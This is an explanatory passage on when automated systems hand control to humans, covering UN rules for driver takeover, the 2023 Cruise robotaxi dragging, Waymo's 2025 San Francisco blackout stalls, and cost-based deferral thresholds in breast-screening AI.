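The unplanned events listed in the regulation are only examples. The definition introduces them with "may include", and a separate clause requires the car to recognize *all* situations in which it needs to give back control. Smoke from a burning field is not among the examples, but if it blocks the cameras' view, the environmental conditions no longer allow the system to operate and the car must ask the driver to take over.

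The design domain sets an outer limit, so nobody has to list everything that could go wrong on a mountain track or a city street. It helps less when something strange happens on a permitted road. For example, a police officer on foot might wave traffic onto the hard shoulder on a clear day. The road is the right kind, the weather is good, the sensors work and the driver is awake. Since all these easily checked conditions are met, the car will ask for help only if its software detects that it can't handle the officer's signals. Otherwise, the car will miss the trigger.

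The regulation deals with this partly by requiring the system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" in traffic conditions that the specific requirements do not cover. That standard is vague too, but assessors apply it to a design before approval, so they have more than a few seconds to think.

### From the demand to a standstill

A transition demand starts with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. The car's screens must stop showing anything the driver was watching. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The car keeps driving throughout. It may slow down, but it normally must not stop yet.

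If the driver does not respond, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, its last resort, at least ten seconds after the demand starts. It switches on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, aiming to decelerate at no more than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The distances below assume that the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate.

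| Stage | Distance travelled at 60 km/h | Distance travelled at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| The demand starts | 0 m | 0 m |
| Latest moment for stronger warnings (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre (10 s) | 167 m | 361 m |
| The car is stationary | 201 m, after 14 s | 524 m, after 19 s |

For a planned exit at 130 km/h, the demand must start at least half a kilometre beforehand, or earlier if the car brakes more gently.

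The driver can take over at any point, including during the manoeuvre. During a demand, gripping the wheel counts as taking over only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. The car can then fade out its steering support. It must not switch to another system that continues to steer or control the speed, which might leave the driver unsure who was driving. Emergency braking must remain available.

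The car must stop in the place that minimizes risk in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, and change lanes to get there if it can. A system limited to 60 km/h may not be able to change lanes, so it may stop in a lane of traffic. After stopping, the car must not move off again without the driver, who has to restart the engine before using the system again. This also gives drivers a reason to respond to the demand to take over.

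### When the car does not wait

Ten seconds is too long to wait in some emergencies. If the car has a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately. It must then carry out this last resort with equipment that may have just failed. The regulation allows for the possibility that such a car can no longer meet all the requirements, but the car should still aim for a safe handover.

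A likely collision has a separate trigger. If the car could avoid another vehicle or an obstacle only by braking at 5 metres per second squared or more, it must perform an *emergency manoeuvre*, braking as hard as necessary and perhaps swerving. A stationary obstacle meets this condition if it is closer than about 28 metres at 60 km/h or 130 metres at 130 km/h, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. The car may prevent the driver from switching the system off until the danger has passed, after which the system continues driving.

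Many unplanned events are not emergencies but leave too little time for a comfortable handover. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects a blocked lane 200 metres ahead, it will get there in five and a half seconds unless it slows down. It can't give the driver ten seconds' notice at that speed, but it has room to brake normally. The regulation requires the car to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive.

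The driver's main job is therefore to continue the journey where the car cannot, and the car has to avoid the collision itself. This is a much safer division of work than the one on flight 447, but it depends on the car detecting the obstacle.

### How long drivers take

Experiments in driving simulators have measured how quickly people take over when asked. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton tested 26 drivers, who either watched the automated system or read while the car drove. The car then asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after watching and 6.1 seconds after reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 seconds to nearly 26.

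Most experiments have put people under more pressure. In "Take Over!" (2013), Gold and colleagues gave 32 drivers either five or seven seconds to take over before reaching an obstacle. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse.

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The mean takeover times in those studies averaged about 2.7 seconds, but ranged from 0.7 seconds to nearly 20. People responded faster in urgent situations or if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, and slower if they had been using a handheld device.

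Ten seconds may be less generous than it looks beside an average of 2.7. That figure is an average of study averages, so it reveals little about the slowest person in each study. Researchers also often stage emergencies, which tend to speed people up, and a driver on a real motorway may be more surprised than a volunteer who has come to a laboratory to test an automated car.

The slow times in Eriksson and Stanton's study may overstate how long drivers need to take over, because the drivers had no reason to hurry. The study also had only 26 drivers, too few to estimate how slow the slowest 1 per cent would be.

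Takeover time also doesn't measure whether the driver understands the situation, just as it wouldn't have measured the pilots' understanding on flight 447. A driver can have both hands on the wheel before noticing that the lane ahead is closed. Regulation 157's attention check helps, because a driver who is looking at the road has at least a chance to see the problem, but it can't establish whether they have understood it.

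### Whether ten seconds suits the slowest drivers

A fixed ten seconds does not suit everyone in these experiments. If a driver needs 15 seconds and the car is travelling at 130 km/h, it will have braked for five seconds and slowed to about 58 km/h by the time the driver takes over. It will still be losing speed quickly, possibly with faster traffic behind. At 60 km/h, the car will have stopped before the same driver is ready. If a driver needs 26 seconds, the car will have stopped first at either speed.

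Because the car can stop by itself, a late response is usually much less dangerous than it would be in an aircraft. But a stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard, and the drivers who are slowest to respond will cause more of these stops. Ten seconds is a minimum, so a manufacturer could have the car wait longer before stopping if it can safely continue. The manufacturer could also have the car make the demand earlier.

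Earlier demands can cause false triggers, where the driver takes over for nothing, because the car has to predict events that are further away. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than a kilometre in 30 seconds. At that distance it may have to rely on a map or a traffic report, and the roadworks may be gone or the rain may have stopped by the time it arrives.

The invented figures below show the trade-off for 100 unplanned events that really do need a driver.

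| Notice before the car starts to stop | False demands | Drivers who take longer than the notice | Times the car starts to stop itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 | 15% | 16.5 |
| 15 s | 30 | 3% | 3.9 |
| 20 s | 80 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| 30 s | 250 | 0.06% | 0.2 |

The last column applies the percentage to all demands, because the car will stop for an unresponsive driver even if the demand was false. Going from 10 to 15 seconds prevents about 13 of these stops but adds 20 false demands, while going from 20 to 30 seconds prevents about one and adds 170.

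The figures also optimistically assume that false demands don't change how drivers behave. With 30 seconds' notice, 250 of the 350 demands are false, and drivers may learn not to hurry. If the share who respond too late rose from 0.06 per cent to 2 per cent, the car would begin stopping itself seven times, which is more often than with 15 seconds' notice.

The best notice period depends on how predictable the event is. An exit on the planned route is certain to arrive, so a car can announce it minutes ahead without risking a false trigger. The car has much less information for predicting a sudden storm. Regulation 157 already treats the two differently, although its ten-second minimum applies to both.

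Another option is for the car to warn the driver early that a handover is likely, and to demand one only when the need is certain. After a false early warning, the driver would then have glanced at the road instead of taking over unnecessarily. Frequent false warnings could still make later ones easier to ignore.

### What Regulation 185 changes

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted UN Regulation 185 and a matching *global technical regulation*. Both cover automated driving systems in general, not just motorway lane keeping, and they include vehicles that never need a driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the rules separate features that need a *fallback user*, someone who must take over when asked, from features that work without one.

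For the first group, the system must check that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If there is no such user, or the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*, a safe and controlled state. The new term describes the state the vehicle should end up in, whereas Regulation 157 describes the last resort as a manoeuvre. A UK paper prepared for the October 2026 talks lists several reasons for entering that state besides a failed handover, including collisions, faults, leaving the design domain and a remote order to stop. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarizes the UK paper.

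The new rules also depend less on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. Manufacturers must instead maintain a safety management system, make a documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitor and report on its performance after sale. This approach suits rules that cover both motorway cars and city shuttles, since no single notice period or stopping distance would fit both. It also leaves more for the manufacturer and the authority to interpret than Regulation 157 does with its fixed times of four and ten seconds.

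Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council already want more specific handover rules, and have proposed amendments for the October talks, which GlobalAutoRegs summarizes. Some would add protections that Regulation 157 already has, such as warnings that grow stronger if the user does not respond and a ban on continuing to watch a film. Another would have the vehicle end the handover and enter a mitigated risk condition if the user is not "suitably engaged" when the available time runs out. These proposals suggest that the text adopted in June left important steps of the handover unclear.

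The same group proposes to allow the early warnings described above by stating that advance notice does not itself start the handover. It also wants control to pass gradually. The system would reduce its steering and braking as the person took over, and could increase them again if the vehicle became unsafe. This would protect a driver who grips the wheel before understanding the situation. But the person and the system would briefly share control, so the car would have to make very clear which of them was doing what.

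Another proposal would require the system to check that the person is in a position to operate the controls and has responded appropriately to the handover, instead of checking for contact with the steering wheel. A sensor can detect a hand on the wheel more easily, but a person can rest a hand there while half asleep.

A person inside a vehicle that needs no fallback user may still ask to drive. The group's amendments would let the system begin that handover only if it assessed the person as available. It is not yet settled how features that need a fallback user and those that don't should differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition. In April 2026 experts recommended leaving an explanation of this point out of the draft because the working group had not fully explored it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The system could also hand over to staff who help a stopped vehicle remotely,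 which the next section discusses.

### When the new rules take effect

Reports of the June vote gave a misleading date for the rules' entry into force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said this would happen in about a month, and ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* said late July 2026.

Regulation 185 was still a draft on 30 July 2026, according to the official notice of that date from the United Nations (2026). Countries that belong to the 1958 agreement have six months from the notice to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027. A wait of this length is normal. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29* (2026) lists new vehicle regulations that the forum adopted in March 2026 and expected to be in force in October.

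The global technical regulation, by contrast, has no common starting date for vehicles on the road. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that the forum's vote formally establishes the text. Each country in a separate 1998 agreement, including the United States, is then expected to begin its own process for writing some or all of it into national law. A country that finds it cannot do so has to explain why.

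China's mandatory standard for automated driving, published on 30 July 2026, will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user does not take over, and the car must be able to change lanes to do so.

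## Driverless cars: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

When a car with conditional automation reaches its limits, it can alert the person behind the wheel to take over. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, so it can stop somewhere safe or send a question to a person in a distant office and wait for the answer.

Both fallbacks have gone wrong in San Francisco. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, stopped after a collision and then pulled over with an injured woman trapped underneath. In December 2025, a power cut caused robotaxis from Waymo, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, to send more requests for help than staff could handle.

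### Stopping and asking

Engineers call the safe stopped state a *minimal risk condition*. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, it need not be the least risky option available.

A car can stop in several ways, and the right one depends on what has gone wrong. Cruise ranked faults by how well the car could still drive. The ranking is in a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services.

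| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Works until the end of its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, then returns for repair |
| 3 | A fault that puts its driving at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, avoiding places such as junctions |
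| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The less the car can do, the sooner it stops and the less it searches for a good place to stop. Cruise had separate responses for collisions, including an emergency stop and an *outermost lane stop*, in which the car moves to the edge of the road before stopping.

The people in the distant office are *remote assistants*. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven companies about them, says they give approvals or clarifications when the driving system meets a confusing situation. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that Waymo's assistants do not steer or drive the cars, and that only a specialist team in the United States could move a stopped one. This is usually less than a full handover, because the assistant answers a question and the car goes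 on driving, though the car still takes up space while it waits for the answer.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal when oncoming traffic made her stop halfway. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her, stopped, and started moving again a twentieth of a second later.

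| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The front bumper hits the woman, and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The car stops |
| 1.83 s | The car starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Mismatched wheel speeds put the car in a degraded state |
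| 8.8 s | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent's report is the main source for these events, but Cruise published it with many redactions. Koopman advises readers to assume it shows the company in the best possible light.

After any collision, Cruise's software estimated how badly the car might have hurt someone and used that estimate to choose how the car would stop. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car had hit it. The software was no longer tracking the woman as a pedestrian, but this made no difference, because Cruise treated everything other than motor vehicles and large objects as a person at risk.

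The software got the location of the impact wrong because it relied on where its sensors had last placed the woman. She was on the ground just ahead of the car, so close that the *lidar* sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car.

A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The software rated a side collision as less severe and chose an outermost lane stop. The published report does not explain that rule, but presumably someone who hits the side of a car has probably fallen clear of it, and a car left in traffic is a hazard. Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of Cruise's robotaxis for stopping and blocking streets may also have encouraged a design that moved quickly out of the way.

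Even then, the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot and looked for another. With a correct map, misclassifying the collision as a side impact would probably have done no further harm.

Koopman also criticizes what the robotaxi did before it hit the woman. The Nissan had struck her 2.9 seconds earlier, in full view of the robotaxi's cameras, and he argues that a collision a few feet away should have been a warning. The robotaxi kept its speed and sent its first braking command only a quarter of a second before impact. Exponent calculates that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had braked when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. It also concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

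### Choosing the fallback as well as the moment

The car detected the collision immediately but started the wrong fallback. This was neither a false trigger nor a missed one. When a system has more than one fallback, the trigger must also select the right one, and a test that checks only whether the trigger fired will not catch this mistake.

But expecting software to diagnose every collision correctly is unrealistic. Exponent observes that an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. That driver might have had no more idea than the software where the woman was, but would have stayed put because of that uncertainty.

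The designers could build the same caution into the rule by comparing the harm from the two possible mistakes. As an invented illustration, suppose that pulling over with a person underneath does 1,000 times as much harm as leaving the car in its lane for a few minutes. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. A glimpse of one leg is not enough evidence to put the chance that low.

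After a collision on a city street with a 25 mph limit, there is a strong case for the car to stay still and wait. The balance of risks would be different on a motorway, where another vehicle might hit a stationary car at high speed, so a rule that always kept the car still would be too simple.

Koopman recommends that after a collision, the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, so the wait could have been short. The woman's lower legs were visible in the left-hand camera throughout.

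The assistants might still have got it wrong. One later described seeing the woman "flung onto hood of AV", but Cruise's incident team first classified the event as a minor collision, apparently because remote assistance had described it that way. There is also no sign that anyone at Cruise alerted the emergency services, whom a bystander had called within two minutes. A person taking a handover remotely can correct the car's choice only if they can see the scene clearly and know what to look for.

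A much simpler check than the collision software ended the dragging. It detected that the wheels were no longer turning at matching speeds, so the car entered a degraded state and stopped about three seconds later. The check established only that the car was not moving properly and did not involve recognizing a person, but without it the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. Like the turbine-driven pump at a nuclear plant, this backup was useful because it did not depend on what had already failed.

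In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The defect, according to the company's description quoted by NHTSA, was that a car might pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after a collision. Cruise said it had updated the software to address the underlying problems. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because officials said Cruise had not told them about the dragging.

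### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described what happened to its cars in a filing of 30 January 2026, in reply to questions from the Public Utilities Commission.

Waymo's cars can handle a dark traffic signal by treating it as a four-way stop, an American type of junction where all drivers stop and take turns to go. But in some cases a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe and appropriate to proceed, and stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo says this keeps an uncertain car from entering a junction when it shouldn't.

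Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the power cut, adds that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. The checks had worked in smaller power cuts. With a small fleet, an unnecessary question took an assistant a moment to answer and delayed one car.

The first traffic signals failed at around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 PM, the cars were sending far more requests for confirmation than usual, and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and began parking the cars or recalling them to its depots.

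Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They had 1,593 "stoppage events", about two per vehicle on average. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. Its account also mistakes the number of stops for the number of vehicles when it refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

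Waymo warns against blaming every stop on the dark signals, because the total may include cars held up by erratic drivers, heavy traffic or an ordinary queue at a merge. That is a fair caution, although stationary robotaxis caused some of the heavy traffic. A two-minute stop and an hour-long stop also count equally in the total. When city supervisors asked how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, Waymo declined to say.

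The 96 per cent includes cars that drove on after an assistant approved their plan, so it doesn't show that the cars hadn't needed help. A better measure would be how often the assistants told a car not to go. If they rarely did, most of the requests were false triggers, but if they often did, removing the checks would let the cars make dangerous mistakes.

### What the city experienced

On 2 March 2026, city supervisors held a hearing on the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor had more success contacting Waymo's executives himself, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

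At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its January filing, Waymo had mentioned only two cars that emergency workers had moved, and declined to speculate about other effects.

The jammed hotline made the stalled cars more dangerous, because a dispatcher who knew that a car was blocking an ambulance had no quick way to tell Waymo to deal with it first. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, admitted at the hearing that the company "did not perform well".

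### How many assistants Waymo has

Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) gives approximately 70 remote assistance agents "on duty worldwide at any given time" as of 17 February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Filling 70 posts around the clock takes nearly 300 people if each works 40 hours a week. After the hearing, The Voice of San Francisco described the agents as a cadre of about 70, which makes the number on duty sound like the whole workforce.

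The figures work out to about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. They are for February, so they do not show how many people were working on the evening of the power cut, or how many were free to help cars in San Francisco. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to give supervisors the ratio of remote operators to cars.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). One supervisor objected to relying on people abroad in a local emergency. Distance may matter if an assistant does not know local roads or the connection is slow, but Waymo attributed the delays to the number of requests. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2026) suggests a better test, which is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together.

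### Why the same staff can be enough one day and not the next

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten assistants are on duty and each request takes half a minute to answer. Together they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 600 requests arrive evenly over an hour, or ten a minute, half the staff are idle at any moment and a car gets its answer almost at once.

Now suppose the same 600 requests arrive in 15 minutes, at 40 a minute. The staff still answer 20 a minute, so the number of waiting cars grows by 20 every minute.

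| Minutes since the surge began | Requests received | Requests answered | Cars waiting | Wait facing a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 600 | 300 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | 600 | 400 | 200 | No new requests |
| 30 | 600 | 600 | 0 | No new requests |

The workload is the same in both cases. But no cars stand still for two minutes or more on the ordinary day, while about 540 of the 600 do in the surge, including the half-minute it takes to answer them.

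Planning for the average workload fails here because the requests share a cause, as faults in reactor channels can. In a citywide power cut, every car faces the same problem on the same evening.

A real surge could be worse than this one, because waiting cars create new problems. If the streets become so confused that each answer takes a minute, the staff can handle only ten requests a minute. After 15 minutes, 450 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait 45 minutes.

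The order in which staff handle requests also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first. If staff take requests in the order they arrive, they may spend their time approving cars that have no room to move. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thought they could cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

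### The repair

One of the two changes Waymo describes in its filing is an internal alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the invented example, an alert set at twice the normal rate could sound within the first minute, with about 20 cars waiting instead of 300. The company could then stop accepting rides, park empty cars and call in more staff.

The other change is that Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout. The cars receive this as extra context, which narrows the trigger. They then ask for a person's approval less often at dark signals in that region.

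An invented example shows how one extra fact can make a question unnecessary. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and that a car mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. When the car detects a dark signal, it is right only about half the time, so it makes sense to ask. Now suppose a blackout leaves nine signals in ten dark. Of every 10,000 signals, 9,000 are dark and 1,000 are working, and the car misreads about one of the working ones. With the same cameras, it is now wrong only about once in 9,000 detections.

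This works only while the marking is accurate. If the power returns and nobody removes the marking, the car will be too confident about a signal it has misread. The marking also doesn't help with other uncertainties, such as whether the driver on the left will take their turn.

In the queue above, a marking that removed half of the requests would bring them down to the 20 a minute that the staff can answer. This would have the same effect as doubling the staff and cost far less than employing ten more people who would have little to do on most days. But if assistants had often been rejecting the cars' plans, removing those requests would also remove a useful check.

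### The objections

Koopman told Fortune that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo had put more cars on the road than it could help at once. He thought it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

Waymo's representatives told the supervisors that the company does not immediately cancel trips in progress, because its protocol is to get passengers safely to their destinations. They also said that the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Neither point strongly justifies accepting new passengers for most of an hour after the surge began. But ending the service does not clear the streets by itself. A car that drives back to its depot through the blackout will meet more dark signals and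 may send more requests, so parking nearby is often better.

The earthquake is a harder case than the power cut, and Waymo's fix covers only part of it. Debris and closed roads could produce many requests unrelated to traffic signals, while the new alert responds to requests about signals. If the mobile network also failed, the cars could not send requests at all, so an alert that counts requests would not go off when help was needed most.

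On 20 December, some cars stayed at the junction when nobody answered. Smith objects to treating a stop like this as an adequate fallback. He says a car that pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver would not arguably belongs in Level 3, the category for cars that depend on a person, rather than Level 4, which is meant for cars that can reach a safe state alone. He has been pressing for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition.

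A time limit would help. If the car got no answer within, say, a minute, it could give up on crossing and pull in at the nearest safe kerb, or turn away from the junction if the road allowed. Letting it cross anyway would be quicker, but a delay caused by busy operators doesn't resolve the uncertainty that prompted the request. The best remedy may be to ask before reaching the junction, while there is still somewhere to pull in.

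### California's rules

The city has little say because the state regulates robotaxis. The state's Public Utilities Commission had opened a review of its rules in August 2025, before the power failed. In January 2026, it asked whether the event raised safety or reliability issues for the review. Waymo replied that it did not, because the company had already identified improvements.

SFCTA says that Waymo is expected to follow the protocols for communicating with emergency services in AB 1777, a state law, and to obey *emergency geofences*, which are instructions to keep out of a particular area. At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the law's 30-second limit for answering emergency services with the wait of about 50 minutes in December.

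The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency services, not to how long a car may wait for an answer to its own request. A company could therefore answer every call from the fire brigade on time and still have hundreds of cars standing at junctions. Geofencing goes further because it lets someone outside the company start a fallback. A fire crew can order cars away from a fire without waiting for Waymo to conclude that it has a problem. On 20 December, the city could see the blocked streets, but only Waymo could decide to suspend the service.

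## Breast screening: choosing the score at which radiologists take over

Somebody has to set the level of uncertainty at which a Waymo car requests human help with a junction. Designers can calculate that level if the system produces a probability and they can put a number on how bad each kind of mistake is. Breast screening is a good place to test such a calculation because programmes screen very large numbers of women and doctors eventually learn which of them had cancer.

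Screening programmes X-ray women's breasts every one to three years. In many European countries two radiologists read each woman's images, or *mammograms*, and the clinic *recalls* her for further tests if they find something suspicious. More than 99 per cent of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on normal images. Software can now give each examination a risk score, and a programme can use the score to decide which examinations a radiologist needs to read.

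### Chow's rule

Suppose a machine sorting cases into classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", can either choose a class or hand the case to a person. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none and a handover carries a penalty of c. If the machine's most likely class has probability p, choosing it carries an average penalty of 1 − p, the probability that it is wrong. The machine should therefore hand over when 1 − p is greater than c, which is when p is less than 1 − c.

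This is *Chow's rule*, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a general form for any number of classes, in which the cost of a handover can vary from case to case. If a handover costs 0.2, the machine decides alone when it is more than 80 per cent sure. With two classes, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so the machine never hands over if a handover costs more than 0.5.

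The machine does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows, using the same cost of 0.2, that once the probability is known to be above 80 per cent, it makes no difference whether it is 88 or 96.

### When a missed cancer costs more than a false alarm

Chow's basic rule gives every error the same penalty, but missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman. Suppose the penalties are 100 for a missed cancer, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a human reading (these figures are invented). If p is now the probability of cancer, the average penalty is 100p for clearing the woman, 1 − p for recalling her and 0.5 for handing her images to a radiologist.

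The machine clears anyone whose probability of cancer, p, is below 0.5 per cent, because clearing then has a lower expected loss (100p) than a handover (0.5). It recalls anyone whose probability is above 50 per cent, because recalling then has a lower expected loss (1 − p) than a handover. A radiologist reads everything in between.

| Probability of cancer | Cost of clearing | Cost of recalling | Cost of a human reading | Cheapest choice |
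|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.5 | Clear |
| 1% | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | Hand over |
| 10% | 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Hand over |
| 40% | 40 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Hand over |
| 80% | 80 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Recall |

The system must assign a 99.5 per cent probability that a woman is healthy before it clears her, but only a 50 per cent probability that she has cancer before it recalls her.

Both thresholds depend heavily on the weight given to a radiologist's reading. A radiologist needs only a minute or two to read a mammogram, while a false alarm means a clinic visit, more tests and days of worry, so a weight of 0.5 is probably too high. At 0.05, the machine may clear only women whose probability of cancer is below 0.05 per cent and recall only those above 95 per cent.

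### Accurate probabilities, perfect readers and unlimited time

The calculation assumes that the machine's probabilities are accurate. A machine is well *calibrated* if, among the women to whom it gives a 0.5 per cent chance of cancer, about one in 200 has it. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. An error in a probability changes the decision only if it moves a case across a threshold. Suppose the machine reports 0.4 per cent for a group of 10,000 women whose true risk is 1.2 per cent. If it clears them all, it misses 120 women with cancer, rather than the 40 expected at the reported risk.

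The calculation also assumes that the radiologist never makes a mistake. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography software on the past examinations of 115,973 British women. They counted every cancer that doctors diagnosed within 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at the time. By that strict measure, the first human reader caught 43.7 per cent of the cancers and the software caught 54.1 per cent.

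*Learning to defer* is a method that includes the radiologist's errors in the calculation. The system uses past readings to estimate how often a radiologist gets each kind of case right. It hands over a case only if the radiologist's expected errors, plus a penalty for using their time, add up to less than its own expected errors.

Suppose that the radiologist misses one cancer in five but never raises a false alarm. With the original costs, a handover costs 0.5 for the reading plus 20p for the cancers the radiologist misses. Clearing costs less than a handover when 100p is less than 0.5 + 20p, so when p is below about 0.6 per cent. Recalling costs less than a handover when 1 − p is less than 0.5 + 20p, so when p is above about 2.4 per cent. The range in which a radiologist decides therefore shrinks from 0.5–50 per cent to 0.6–2.4 per cent. If a woman has a 10 per cent chance of cancer, a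 recall costs 0.9 and a handover costs 2.5, of which 2 comes from the chance that the radiologist misses her cancer.

That result depends on the reader missing one cancer in five at every level of risk. A radiologist who knows that the score is high may look harder and miss fewer, which would widen the range again. Because a reader's average accuracy can be misleading, a system that learns to defer needs a separate estimate for each kind of case.

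Handing over only some cases can work better than relying on the software or the radiologist alone. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test in which software cleared the cases it was confident were normal and helped a radiologist with the rest. The software alone caught 84.6 per cent of cancers (its *sensitivity*), the average unaided radiologist caught 87.2 per cent, and the two together caught 89.8 per cent. The combination also raised fewer false alarms than either alone.

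Software can also be used to check human readers' decisions. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the British GEMINI study, in which two people read every mammogram without seeing the software's result. If the human decision was not to recall but the software's result indicated recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the mammogram.

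The calculation also assumes that a radiologist is always free. Waymo's power cut was an extreme example of what happens when too few people are available. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes *bounded abstention*, a method by the researcher Pietraszek that minimizes cost while keeping the share of handovers below a fixed limit. In the screening example, this means raising the price of a reading until the staff can handle the number of handovers. At a price of 0.8, the machine clears women with scores below 0.8 per cent and recalls those with scores above 20 per cent, so radiologists see only the cases in which clearing and recalling would each have an expected cost of at least 0.8.

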